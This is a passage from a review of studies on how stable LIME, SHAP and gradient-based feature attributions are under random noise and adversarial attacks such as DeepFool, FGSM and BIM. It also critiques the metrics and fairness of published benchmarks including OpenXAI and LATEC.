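minimise ‖δ‖₂ over δ, subject to different predicted classes for x and x + δ

DeepFool treats the model as linear near the current input, steps to the nearest class boundary of that linear model, and repeats until the class changes. It has no fixed perturbation budget, so an input far from a boundary moves further than one close to it.

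For each dataset, Munilla and Khammas used LIME and KernelSHAP to explain 100 random test inputs before and after the attack. KernelSHAP used ten cluster centres from the training data as its background. The score is the fraction of the ten top-ranked features that stayed in the top ten. For a dataset with M features, two random lists of ten would share 10/M of their features on average, and the table includes this figure for comparison.

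| Dataset | Features | Two random lists | SHAP | LIME | Predictions changed by DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge-IIoT | 63 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 84–86% |
| N-BaIoT | 115 | 0.09 | 0.32 | 0.43 | 80–99% |
| BoT-IoT | 19 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.85 | 99–100% |

LIME kept more of its top features than SHAP did on all three datasets, and each difference was statistically significant. The last column gives the range across three neural networks. The paper doesn't name the classifier behind the overlap scores, but it was probably one of these networks, because DeepFool needs gradients and the only other classifier was a random forest.

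The higher overlap doesn't show that LIME's explanations were better. Most attacks changed the prediction, so a faithful explanation may have had to change too. A faithful explanation doesn't always change with the prediction, because a short step across a linear model's decision boundary barely alters any feature's contribution.

SHAP's result on BoT-IoT is stranger, because 0.45 is below the overlap expected between two random lists. The attack must have systematically pushed features out of the top ten. This could happen if the researchers ranked signed attributions, since features that supported the original class may count against it after the attack. Their formulas don't specify whether they ranked signed or absolute values.

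LIME's lead may also be partly due to its default binning of numeric features, because a small perturbation leaves most features in the same bin. Munilla and Khammas didn't report a control with random noise of the same size, which would have shown how much of the change in either method's explanations was specific to DeepFool.

Two other tests in the same study favoured SHAP. In one, the researchers added a meaningless feature to the data before training. After the attack, LIME ranked this feature at or near the top in the examples they show, while SHAP kept more of the original features. The paper doesn't report how often this happened across many inputs.

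The other test, called completeness, measured how often at least one of a method's top features was among those that DeepFool had changed. SHAP scored higher on all three datasets. The test is lenient because DeepFool can change many features slightly and a single match is enough.

### Small random noise on tree models

In *Explainability in action*, Qureshi, Noor and colleagues (2026) found SHAP more stable than LIME. They trained a 100-tree random forest on each of four healthcare datasets and explained its predictions for the test patients with LIME and TreeSHAP. They then added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to every feature and explained the predictions again. They scored each method by summing the absolute changes in all its attributions for each patient and averaging over patients, so a lower score means more stable explanations.

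| Dataset | Records, including training data | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caesarean sections | 26,284 | 0.0477 | 0.0002 |
| Diabetic retinopathy | 1,151 | 0.0428 | 0.0132 |
| Breast cancer | 569 | 0.0422 | 0.0078 |
| Early signs of diabetes | 520 | 0.0672 | 0.0002 |

LIME's attributions changed about three times as much as SHAP's on retinopathy, five times as much on breast cancer, and more than 200 times as much on the other two datasets. The largest gaps are probably due to how trees handle coded answers. The early-diabetes data consist mostly of yes-or-no symptoms. If the codes are 0 and 1, a tree separates them at 0.5, and noise of 0.01 almost never moves a patient to another branch. TreeSHAP then returns identical attributions. The retinopathy and breast-cancer data contain more continuous measurements, and noise can move them across a threshold.

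LIME's scores also include its sampling error, which the study doesn't separate from the effect of the noise. The noise affects features unevenly, since 0.01 is negligible for an age in years but could be large for a quantity measured in hundredths.

Qureshi and colleagues say that their scores are not "a model-independent or clinically validated ranking". They applied LIME and SHAP only to random forests. On the retinopathy data, the random forest had the lowest F1 score (a measure of classification performance) of the five models they trained. They also note that the noise can produce impossible patient records, such as one with a fraction of a symptom.

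### The ranking reverses on neural networks

In August, Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, tested tree models and a neural network on the same data. Their dataset has 253 records on food security in Madagascar, with 83 features and four levels of malnutrition. They explained 30 test records and perturbed each one ten times with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1. After rescaling each explanation so that its importances added up to 1, they calculated

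robustness(x) = 1 − average JSD between the explanations of x and x + δ

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures the difference between two distributions and equals 0 when they are identical, so a robustness of 1 means that the explanation never changed. XGBoost, listed in the table, is another type of tree ensemble.

| Model | Version of SHAP | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | TreeSHAP | 0.902 | 0.700 |
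| XGBoost | TreeSHAP | 0.978 | 0.658 |
| Neural network | KernelSHAP | 0.694 | 0.738 |

SHAP's explanations were clearly more stable than LIME's on the tree models, but LIME's were slightly more stable on the network. Ralinirina and colleagues suggest that KernelSHAP's sampling error removed SHAP's advantage on the network.

The best score in the table, 0.978, is partly due to explanations in which every attribution is zero. For some records, TreeSHAP gave all 83 features an attribution of zero on XGBoost, which left the divergence undefined, so the researchers added a tiny constant to every attribution. If the attributions are all zero both before and after the noise, every feature then gets a share of 1/83 each time, and the explanation receives a perfect robustness score even though it provides no information about the model.

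The study also measured fidelity, its term for faithfulness, by replacing the k top-ranked features with their average values:

fidelity(k) = 1 − |f(x) − f(x with the top k features replaced)| / |f(x)|

The formula gives a value of 1 when replacing the top features doesn't change the model's output, so a value near 1 implies that those features matter little. Ralinirina and colleagues interpret it as evidence that they matter. On the neural network, replacing LIME's top three features changed the output by 1.6% on average, compared with 16.1% for SHAP's top three. SHAP therefore found the more influential features, although Ralinirina and colleagues credit LIME with finding "genuinely important" features.

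The error also affects the paper's Trust Score, which averages robustness and fidelity. The published scores for the network are 0.81 for LIME and 0.73 for SHAP. Replacing fidelity with 1 − fidelity gives about 0.43 for LIME and 0.47 for SHAP, which reverses their order.

This experiment is weak evidence that LIME is steadier on neural networks, because it used 30 records and found a gap of only 0.04. Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) provide more evidence in *Beyond single-model XAI*. They trained a neural network on each of five datasets and generated neighbours for every test input. To keep the neighbours close to realistic data, they moved each numeric feature about 5% of the way towards a representative data point from a nearby cluster and gave each categorical feature a 5% chance of taking that point's value. They discarded any neighbour with a different predicted class, then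 averaged Spearman's correlation between the original input's explanation and those of the remaining neighbours.

| Dataset | Test inputs | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (census income) | 1,000 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Bank (marketing calls) | 1,000 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| HELOC (home-equity credit) | 500 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| Cancer | 50 | 0.56 | 0.17 |
| White wine | 200 | 0.54 | 0.36 |

LIME was more stable than SHAP on all five datasets, though both methods did badly. Changes in the predicted class might explain SHAP's lower scores in the DeepFool experiment, but not here.

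The SHAP scores are surprisingly low, since a correlation of 0.10 means that very similar inputs received almost unrelated rankings. DeepLIFT was much steadier on the same networks, which suggests that the networks were not behaving erratically. The comparison appears in a short appendix that doesn't report how many samples LIME and SHAP used or what background data SHAP received. Too few samples could have lowered both methods' scores, possibly by different amounts.

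### How much TreeSHAP changes when the prediction does not

Tolay (2026), in *Beyond Detection Accuracy*, also from August, returned to intrusion detection with stricter control over the predictions. Tolay contrasts this design with that of Munilla and Khammas, whose attack was meant to change the model's decisions. Tolay selected 50 benign and 50 malicious records from CICIoT2023, a network traffic dataset with 39 features.

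For each record, Tolay generated ten candidate perturbations and kept up to five that left the predicted class unchanged and changed the model's estimated probability of an attack by no more than 0.05. Tolay added noise only to nine continuous traffic statistics, such as traffic rate, and left flags and counts fixed. The noise had a standard deviation of ε times each feature's interquartile range, the distance between its 25th and 75th percentiles.

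The table gives results for ε = 0.005, 0.01 and 0.02, in that order. The first score is the Jaccard similarity of the top five features, and the second is the total change in the attributions, adjusted for their size.

| Model | Top-5 similarity (higher is steadier) | Change in attributions (lower is steadier) |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.91 / 0.87 / 0.82 | 0.12 / 0.16 / 0.20 |
| Random forest | 0.91 / 0.89 / 0.86 | 0.06 / 0.10 / 0.13 |
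| XGBoost | 0.82 / 0.78 / 0.75 | 0.17 / 0.19 / 0.22 |

TreeSHAP has no sampling error, so these changes reflect how the trees respond to the perturbed features. For XGBoost, the typical perturbation replaced one of the top five features even though the prediction barely changed. On all three models, attributions changed more for malicious traffic than for benign traffic. For the decision tree with ε = 0.01, the average change was 0.28 for malicious records and 0.05 for benign ones.

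Tolay didn't test LIME, so the experiment can't rank it against SHAP. It does show that TreeSHAP's attributions can shift noticeably under small noise even when the prediction stays nearly constant. The test was also mild, because it excluded the perturbations that affected the model most.

### Models whose correct attributions are known

An older study compared stability with accuracy. Akhavan Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models*, used logistic regression and naive Bayes, two models simple enough to reveal each feature's exact contribution. For logistic regression with two classes, the logarithm of the odds is a sum:

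log [P(class 1) / P(class 0)] = w₀ + w₁x₁ + … + w_M x_M

The correct attribution to feature i is then wᵢxᵢ. The researchers tested LIME, KernelSHAP and local permutation importance on 20 tabular datasets, using 5,000 samples per explanation for LIME and KernelSHAP. Local permutation importance replaces one feature at a time with values from other data points and averages the change in output.

These are the averages for logistic regression and naive Bayes, in that order:

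| Score | Better when | LIME | SHAP | Permutation importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local Lipschitz estimate | lower | 2.17 / 2.62 | 0.17 / 0.44 | 0.19 / 0.90 |
| Spearman's correlation with the correct attributions | higher | 0.50 / 0.55 | 0.40 / 0.40 | 0.55 / 0.63 |

SHAP was the most stable method and LIME the least, but LIME's rankings were closer to the correct ones than SHAP's. Permutation importance had the most accurate rankings. On two other measures of accuracy, cosine and Euclidean similarity, LIME came first for both models. Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues conclude that researchers should assess stability and accuracy separately.

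LIME's advantage in accuracy depended on how the researchers scaled the data. The results above use standardised numeric features, which have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. With two other common scalings, SHAP was more accurate than LIME for logistic regression on all three measures, but LIME remained more accurate for naive Bayes.

SHAP's low accuracy on logistic regression is also hard to attribute to Shapley values themselves. For a sum like the one above, the exact SHAP value of feature i is wᵢ × (xᵢ − the feature's average in the background data). If every feature is standardised and the background is the whole training set, that average is 0 and SHAP gives the correct answer. So the errors must come from the choice of background, categorical features or the software's settings.

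The stability test added noise with a standard deviation of 1, equal to that of a standardised feature, and compared each input with only three noisy versions. Changes this large would often move a feature into another of LIME's default bins, where its attribution can jump. The small steps in the DeepFool experiment would do so much less often. The Lipschitz formula printed in the paper also measures changes in the model's output instead of the explanation. That would give all three methods the same score, so the scores in the table must have been calculated differently.

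### Where "SHAP is steadier than LIME" holds

| Study | Model | Version of SHAP | Perturbation | Steadier method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qureshi and colleagues | Random forest | TreeSHAP | Random noise | SHAP, 4 of 4 datasets |
| Ralinirina and colleagues | Random forest, XGBoost | TreeSHAP | Random noise | SHAP, both models |
| Ralinirina and colleagues | Neural network | KernelSHAP | Random noise | LIME, slightly |
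| Vascotto and colleagues | Neural networks | Model-agnostic | Random, same predicted class | LIME, 5 of 5 datasets |
| Munilla and Khammas | Probably a neural network | KernelSHAP | DeepFool | LIME, 3 of 3 datasets |
| Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues | Logistic regression, naive Bayes | KernelSHAP | Large random noise | SHAP, both models on average |

The claim holds in every comparison that applied TreeSHAP to an ensemble of trees, but fails in the comparisons on neural networks, all of which used a model-agnostic version of SHAP. Because the model and the version of SHAP changed together, we can't tell from these studies which one caused the difference. TreeSHAP may do well because it has no sampling error, or because small noise often leaves an input on the same branches of every tree.

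Running KernelSHAP, TreeSHAP and LIME on the same forest would help settle this. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) did part of this by applying KernelSHAP and LIME to a random forest. When Patel grouped ages into bins, SHAP's attribution to age changed more than LIME's, although LIME varied more between repeated runs. This is weak evidence that trees alone don't make SHAP steadier, since grouping ages is different from adding noise.

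Only Munilla and Khammas tested an adversary, which targeted the prediction. The other studies in the table used random changes, so none attacked the LIME or SHAP explanations themselves. If a lender is worried that applicants will adjust their details to hide the real reason for a decision, these results don't show which method would be harder to manipulate.

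## Comparisons that set gradient methods beside SHAP and LIME

Gradient methods need a model with useful gradients, so comparisons of all three families provide little evidence about tree ensembles, where SHAP had its clearest lead over LIME. On the models they cover, most of these comparisons have found the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients more stable than LIME and KernelSHAP, though part of that advantage comes from how researchers measured stability.

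### An early comparison on handwritten digits

In 2018, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola compared LIME, SHAP, saliency maps, Gradient × Input, Integrated Gradients, LRP and occlusion on a convolutional network trained on MNIST. Occlusion covers one part of the image at a time and records how the output changes. For each of 100 test digits, they searched for the change of at most 0.1 per pixel that gave the highest local Lipschitz estimate. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that limit is about 25 brightness levels, three times the largest that Ghorbani and colleagues allowed.

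Small changes to the input affected every method's explanations considerably, and LIME's the most. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola blamed LIME's superpixels, which make its explanations coarse, and concluded that methods that query the model with altered inputs are more prone to instability than gradient methods. They plotted the scores without giving figures, so the size of the gap is unclear. LIME's sampling error might account for its result, because a search for the largest ratio also picks out pairs of explanations that differ by chance. The search was shorter for LIME and SHAP, which should have made both look more stable, so the difference in search length can't explain the result.

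Gradient explanations were also vulnerable in the same study, which included attacks on a few ImageNet photographs classified by a ResNet. For one picture of a bull mastiff, the saliency map changed markedly while the network's confidence fell only from 0.7308 to 0.7307.

For their tests on tabular data, they trained random forests on several standard datasets and used logistic regression for COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants. They treated these models as black boxes, so they tested only LIME and SHAP, because the other methods need gradients or internal activations. Their conclusion about the two kinds of method therefore rests mainly on one network and 100 digits.

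Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola also asked whether an explanation should be stable when the model itself isn't, and suggested that this depends on what the explanation is for. An engineer debugging a model may want to see every influence on the output, including background noise that matters for one image and not for the next. Someone who wants to understand the phenomenon behind the data needs the influences that persist across similar inputs, so the explanation may have to be more stable than the model.

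### Tiny random changes to tabular data

Agarwal, Ley and colleagues (2022) built *OpenXAI*, a public benchmark that covers LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient methods (the gradient, Gradient × Input, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad). It also includes a control that gives every feature a random score. They explained the predictions of a logistic regression and a ReLU network with two hidden layers for up to 1,000 test inputs from each of eight tabular datasets.

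OpenXAI perturbs inputs randomly rather than with an optimised attack. For each input, the benchmark draws 1,000 neighbours by adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.00001 to features scaled from 0 to 1. It then selects 100 with the same predicted class as the input and records the largest proportional change in the explanation, relative to the change in the model's internal representation.

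The table below comes from the March 2024 revision. Each cell gives the result for logistic regression first and the neural network second. The values are logarithms of the average score, and lower values mean steadier explanations. They appear to be natural logarithms, so a difference of 1 means the average scores differ by a factor of about 2.7.

| Method | HELOC | Adult | COMPAS | Give Me Some Credit |
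|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | −0.42 / 2.03 | 0.23 / 1.97 | 0.06 / 2.83 | 1.27 / 2.94 |
| Gradient | 1.89 / 3.00 | 2.34 / 3.98 | 1.86 / 3.96 | 2.86 / 3.78 |
| Gradient × Input | 3.64 / 3.18 | 3.46 / 4.02 | 4.37 / 4.30 | 4.79 / 3.96 |
| SHAP | 12.01 / 10.54 | 12.12 / 12.01 | 12.00 / 10.39 | 13.18 / 9.94 |
| LIME | 12.82 / 10.32 | 14.23 / 9.67 | 11.87 / 15.13 | 13.48 / 9.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 12.27 / 10.85 | 13.33 / 13.98 | 13.72 / 17.21 | 11.97 / 10.28 |
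| Random scores | 14.10 / 11.52 | 14.43 / 12.03 | 14.04 / 12.88 | 14.97 / 11.51 |

The top three methods always rank in the same order, but the order of the other three, SHAP, LIME and SmoothGrad, depends on the dataset and the model. For logistic regression, SHAP was the most stable of these three on HELOC and Adult, LIME on COMPAS, and SmoothGrad on Give Me Some Credit. For the network, LIME was the most stable of the three on every dataset except COMPAS, where SHAP was. The order changed again when Agarwal, Ley and colleagues used a score that divides by the change in the input instead. For logistic regression, SHAP then came first of the three on both COMPAS and Give Me Some Credit, and the three were nearly tied on Adult.

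The gap between the two groups is very large. On HELOC with logistic regression, SHAP's score is about 25,000 times the gradient's. But SmoothGrad, also a gradient method, has an even higher score than SHAP. With unlimited samples, SmoothGrad should be roughly as steady as the gradient here, because it averages gradients that all point in the same direction. Its poor score almost certainly comes from sampling error.

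All three methods with poor scores use random samples, and the benchmark divides their sampling error by a very small number. Suppose an input with 20 features has a length of 2, and two runs of a method on it differ by 1%. Noise of 0.00001 per feature moves the input by about 0.000045. If the second run is on the moved input, the 1% difference alone produces a log score of about 6 on the version that divides by the proportional change in the input. The gradient's scores on that version were between 2.3 and 3.8 for logistic regression on these four datasets. OpenXAI fixes the random seed for its explanation methods, but the high scores of the random control suggest that neighbouring inputs still received different random draws.

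A step of 0.000045 will also rarely cross a boundary where a ReLU unit switches on or off, so it rarely exposes the main weakness of gradient methods, which is that the gradient can change abruptly at these boundaries. The benchmark therefore tests whether a method gives repeatable results on almost identical inputs, and offers little evidence about how it responds to the larger changes that an attacker or a faulty sensor might cause.

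Averaging can also let a single input dominate the score. For the network on OpenXAI's synthetic dataset, SmoothGrad scored 30.6, compared with 10.8 for random explanations. The standard error was 1.00 on the logarithmic scale, about what we would expect if one input supplied nearly the whole average. An explanation close to zero could make one input's score that large, because the score is divided by the explanation's size.

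### Differences between demographic groups

OpenXAI also compares explanations for men and women on the German Credit and Adult datasets. The published comparison scores faithfulness by adding a little noise to the features an explanation ranked as unimportant and measuring how far the predicted probability moves. A smaller movement suggests a better explanation. Agarwal, Ley and colleagues found that scores differed between men and women for several methods, most notably Gradient × Input and SHAP on Adult.

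These two methods also had the worst averages on Adult. For logistic regression, the probability moved by about 0.125 with their explanations and by 0.063 to 0.065 with the other four, so the difference between groups could also be larger. The model could add to the gap because a logistic curve is steepest at a probability of 0.5. The same noise therefore moves the prediction further for a group whose members are closer to 0.5, even if the explanations are equally good.

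The comparison doesn't show whether explanations are less stable for one sex than for the other. A difference would matter to a lender because a rejected applicant whose explanation is unstable might get a different reason after a trivial correction to the application form.

### When the correct answer is a gradient

Stability is of little use without faithfulness, and some comparisons check the explanations against a known answer. The choice of answer can decide which family wins. For logistic regression, OpenXAI treats the model's coefficients as the correct explanation. These are the average Spearman correlations with that answer:

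| Method | HELOC | Adult |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| LIME | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| SHAP | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.29 | 0.22 |

The gradient of a logistic regression is always proportional to its coefficients, so the perfect scores follow from the definition. Integrated Gradients also scores perfectly because OpenXAI leaves out its final step, multiplying by the feature's distance from the baseline. SHAP and Gradient × Input estimate contributions, which depend on both the coefficient and the feature's value. Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues used such contributions as the correct answer for the same type of model. SHAP's low scores in OpenXAI mostly reflect this difference in what the methods measure.

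*Robustness of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Industrial Process Modelling* (Kantz, Staudinger and colleagues, 2024), a study of steelmaking, has the same difficulty. The researchers simulated an electric arc furnace, which melts metal with a powerful electric current. The task was to predict the share of carbon in the steel from settings such as oxygen supply and arc power. Because the simulator was differentiable, they could compute how strongly each setting actually affected the carbon content.

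The researchers added increasing amounts of noise to the training data, trained several models and then explained predictions for clean test data. The experiment therefore measures what happens when a model learns from poor sensor readings, rather than how an explanation changes when its own input changes. They repeated it 50 times at each noise level, on about 10,000 simulated batches of steel and on a toy problem with two features.

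On the furnace data, methods that average gradients over similar inputs came close to the simulator's true sensitivities when explaining LightGBM, a tree ensemble. Gradients are normally zero for trees, so Kantz and colleagues estimated them from the difference in output between separate points. The gradient-based methods' scores depended heavily on how well the model had learned the process. A little training noise improved their scores for LightGBM, perhaps because it smoothed the model. On the toy data, LIME and SHAP failed to recover the true sensitivities even without noise.

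Kantz and colleagues acknowledge that their score favours methods that measure sensitivity. The problem goes further than this, because of how they put the methods on a common scale. If wᵢ is a method's attribution to feature i, the score first computes

w̃ᵢ = wᵢ × xᵢ

and then rescales the results for each input so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. It treats the true sensitivities in the same way and measures the average squared difference. The multiplication turns a gradient into a contribution. A SHAP value is already a contribution, so the score counts the feature's value twice.

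For example, suppose that the true process and the model are both f = x₁ + x₂ and the input is (−3, 2). The true sensitivities are (1, 1). Multiplying them by the input gives (−3, 2), so x₂ ranks higher. With a baseline of zero, the SHAP values are also (−3, 2), but multiplying them by the input gives (9, 4), so x₁ ranks higher. With two features, the rescaling always gives one feature 0 and the other 1, so the score for this input is the worst possible even though the SHAP values are correct. The furnace study is good evidence that SHAP shouldn't replace a gradient when an engineer wants to know the effect of a small adjustment, but it can't show that SHAP is less reliable at its own task.

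### Images, volumes and point clouds

The largest comparison of the families is LATEC, a benchmark from Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*. It tests 17 explanation methods with 20 scores on three kinds of data:

- images, including everyday photographs, retinal scans and aerial views;
- volumes, which are three-dimensional medical scans;
- point clouds, which describe the surface of an object as a set of points in space.

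For each kind of data, Klein and colleagues used three datasets and three network architectures, of which two were convolutional or similar and one was a transformer.

Six of the 20 scores measure robustness: the local Lipschitz estimate, max-sensitivity, continuity and the three relative stability scores. For each score, Klein and colleagues combined the results from all the datasets and networks and ranked the methods. The table gives each method's average rank across the six scores, where 1 is the most stable. They ranked 17 methods on images and volumes and 14 on point clouds, so the middle rank is 9 for images and volumes and 7.5 for point clouds.

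| Method | Images | Volumes | Point clouds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected Gradients | 4.2 | 5.3 | 7.5 |
| Gradient | 5.5 | 5.7 | 6.7 |
| DeepLIFT SHAP | 7.7 | 9.8 | 7.0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 8.3 | 6.8 | 7.3 |
| Gradient × Input | 9.8 | 10.8 | 8.8 |
| KernelSHAP | 14.5 | 14.5 | 9.0 |
| LIME | 14.5 | 12.3 | 13.2 |

Expected Gradients, which some software calls Gradient SHAP, is a version of Integrated Gradients that averages over many baselines and approximates Shapley values. It was the most stable of the 17 methods on images, while KernelSHAP, also from the SHAP family, tied with LIME for last. Stability here depended more on whether a method computes gradients or samples altered inputs than on whether it belongs to the SHAP family.

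Klein and colleagues describe the robustness of LIME and KernelSHAP as very low on every kind of data. This is too strong for KernelSHAP on point clouds, where its average rank of 9.0 was the same as DeepLIFT's and close to Gradient × Input's. They advise against using LIME and KernelSHAP for high-dimensional data, partly because the results on images and volumes depend on how the researcher divides the input into regions, and adjusting that division for each case takes a long time.

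The average ranks conceal large differences between scores. These are the ranks on images:

| Method | Lipschitz | Max-sensitivity | Continuity | Relative to input / output / representation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 1 | 1 | 13 | 11 / 12 / 12 |
| Gradient | 7 | 8 | 9 | 3 / 3 / 3 |
| Expected Gradients | 9 | 7 | 6 | 1 / 1 / 1 |
| LIME | 16 | 16 | 4 | 17 / 17 / 17 |
| KernelSHAP | 17 | 17 | 5 | 16 / 16 / 16 |

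Integrated Gradients would look best in a study that used only max-sensitivity, and Expected Gradients would look best in one that used only relative stability. If the study used only continuity, LIME would rank above all three gradient methods in this table. Klein and colleagues cite such conflicts as a reason not to rely on one or two scores.

A more formal test of agreement checked whether a method's ranks varied less between scores than random ranks would. Across robustness, faithfulness and complexity on images, the scores agreed in a large majority of cases for KernelSHAP, Expected Gradients and DeepLIFT SHAP, but in only about 27% of cases for Gradient × Input and DeepLIFT. No single dataset or network was responsible for the disagreement.

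The six robustness metrics agree partly because they overlap. The three relative scores share a numerator and give almost the same ranks, so the average of the six ranks counts nearly the same measurement three times. The Lipschitz estimate and max-sensitivity are also closely related. Weighting these two groups and continuity equally would change the average ranks on images from 14.5 to 12.3 for LIME and 12.7 for KernelSHAP. Both would still rank below the other five methods in the first LATEC table, so the main result does not change.

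LATEC leaves out text because language has its own explanation methods and scores, and OpenXAI's first release covers only tabular data. Therefore, neither benchmark is evidence about language models.

Smaller comparisons have been less likely to identify a best method. Galinkin (2022), in *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods*, assessed LIME, SmoothGrad and SHAP for stability, the number of samples they need and their usefulness, and concluded that relying on any of them may be worse than using no explanation. Rajhans and Khawarey (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, cite a study by Warnecke and colleagues that compared SHAP, LIME and gradient methods on security classifiers and found that explanation quality varied substantially with both the method and the model. Warnecke and colleagues evaluated faithfulness, not stability under attack.

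### Attacks on image classifiers

The benchmarks above don't aim an attack at each explanation. Neither does *Impact of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Model Explainability* (Nur and Sadat, 2024), which compares LIME, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM under attacks that target the prediction. Grad-CAM uses the gradient of the class score with respect to the feature maps of a late layer, rather than the input pixels. It averages those gradients to weight each feature map, then sums the weighted maps into a coarse heat map.

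Their first attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), moves every pixel by the same amount in the direction that increases the model's error:

x_adv = x + ε × sign(∇ₓJ)

J is the model's loss on the correct label. The second, the basic iterative method (BIM), takes several smaller steps of this kind and keeps the total change within ε. Nur and Sadat set ε to 2.5% and used ten steps for BIM. On 189 ImageNet photographs, a pre-trained EfficientNet's accuracy fell from 89.94% to 58.73% with FGSM and to 45.50% with BIM.

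The explanation scores barely changed. For each image, Nur and Sadat used a segmentation model to outline the object and treated the outlined area as the correct explanation. They then compared that area with the top 15% of pixels from each heat map by computing the intersection over union, which is the area the two share divided by the total area they cover. A perfect match would score 100%.

| Method | No attack | FGSM | BIM |
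|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 34.66% | 33.67% | 32.75% |
| LIME | 24.78% | 24.57% | 24.63% |
| SmoothGrad | 19.83% | 19.63% | 19.46% |

SmoothGrad's nearly constant score does not establish robustness, because the study compared each heat map with the object's outline and not with the heat map from before the attack. Suppose the object fills 30% of the image, and the heat map highlights 15%, half of it on the object. The two share 7.5% of the image and together cover 37.5%, which gives a score of 20%. After an attack, the heat map could highlight a completely different 15% of the image, half of it on another part of the object, and still score 20%.

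A faithful heat map could also reasonably stay on the object after an attack. The images came from the early ImageNet classes, which are mostly animals. If an attack makes the network misclassify one kind of bird as another, the network may still be relying on the pixels that show the bird. The averages also include failed attacks, since the model still classified 86 of the 189 images correctly after BIM.

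Nur and Sadat suggest that their scores may not be sensitive enough to detect an attack. Their second score, the average difference between the heat map and the outline, supports this caution. BIM affected LIME the most on this score, although LIME had changed least on the first. The experiment shows that accuracy can fall sharply without heat maps moving off the object on average, but it can't establish which method's explanations are more robust.

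*Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition*, by Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues, used a better-suited test, a top-k explanation attack that changed each pixel by at most two brightness levels. For each explanation method, the researchers attacked 100 images from each of three datasets, which cover skin lesions, retinal scans and chest X-rays.

The table gives their results for a ResNet-50. The first number in each cell is structural similarity, which compares the local brightness, contrast and pattern of two heat maps. The second is spatial agreement, which blurs each heat map slightly before comparing them so that highlights in nearly the same place count as matching. Both equal 1 for identical explanations.

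| Method | Skin lesions | Retinal scans | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 0.62 / 0.78 | 0.77 / 0.74 | 0.64 / 0.75 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.53 / 0.58 | 0.53 / 0.55 | 0.41 / 0.53 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.47 / 0.62 | 0.73 / 0.58 | 0.39 / 0.65 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.28 / 0.65 | 0.68 / 0.60 | 0.32 / 0.67 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.23 / 0.66 | 0.53 / 0.55 | 0.31 / 0.67 |
| Gradient | 0.29 / 0.75 | 0.30 / 0.62 | 0.31 / 0.76 |

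SmoothGrad was the most stable method in five of the six comparisons. The plain gradient scored poorly on structural similarity but ranked first or second on spatial agreement, apparently because the attack rearranged the speckles in the gradient map without moving the highlighted region very far.

One difference from LATEC is that Klein and colleagues found adding SmoothGrad to other methods did not substantially improve robustness, so they left it out of their ranking. Averaging over noise may help more against a targeted attack than on LATEC's scores.

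Repetto and colleagues also tested ordinary image faults. For the ResNet-50 on skin lesions, SmoothGrad's structural similarity was 0.62 after both the attack and a reduction in contrast, and 0.61 after both JPEG compression and speckle noise. Four such different changes are unlikely to do the same amount of damage, so most of the difference probably comes from SmoothGrad's own random noise. Running SmoothGrad twice on the unchanged image would test this. If the score were again about 0.6, the attack would have had almost no effect, and SmoothGrad would be even more resistant than the table suggests.

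Grad-CAM++, a refinement of Grad-CAM, did better than SmoothGrad on both similarity and agreement under these natural faults. Its structural similarity was 0.95 after the contrast change and 0.78 after either JPEG compression or speckle noise. The attack reduced it to 0.53, so a method that handles poor image quality well may still be easy to manipulate. JPEG compression also lowered the network's accuracy from about 91% to 77%, and speckle noise lowered it to 73%, so some of the changes in the explanations may have been justified.

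Repetto and colleagues didn't test LIME or SHAP. Among the comparisons here that include LIME, SHAP and gradient methods, only Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's describes an optimised search for the input change that most alters each explanation. They ran that search across all three families on only 100 handwritten digits and a few photographs.

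## Why many comparisons are unfair

A comparison of explanation methods is fair only if nothing except the methods differs. In most studies so far, something else also differed, such as the effort put into finding a bad case, the number of random samples, the scale of the scores or the model itself. The resulting bias doesn't always favour the same family of methods.

### Unequal search effort

A study can report only the worst change it found, so a method tested with fewer perturbations tends to look more stable. In the earlier example of max(x₁, x₂) at (1.03, 1.00), 40 random perturbations would miss the gradient's switch 28% of the time, while 200 would almost never miss it.

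Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola searched for small input changes that would most alter each method's explanations, using 40 tries for LIME and SHAP and 200 for the gradient methods. A search with fewer tries is less likely to find a large change in the explanation, so the comparison favours LIME and SHAP. The size of this bias can't be calculated from the number of tries alone, because the optimiser learned from earlier tries. LIME still came out least stable.

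The quality of the search matters as well as its length. *SAFARI* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) compared random sampling with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly favours the perturbed images that change the explanation most, combines pairs of them and alters the results at random. Both searches used 500,000 samples. The table gives the average local Lipschitz estimate each found on 100 images.

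| Dataset | Random sampling | Genetic algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.8 | 13.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 40.2 | 314.9 |
| CelebA (faces) | 3.6 | 65.6 |

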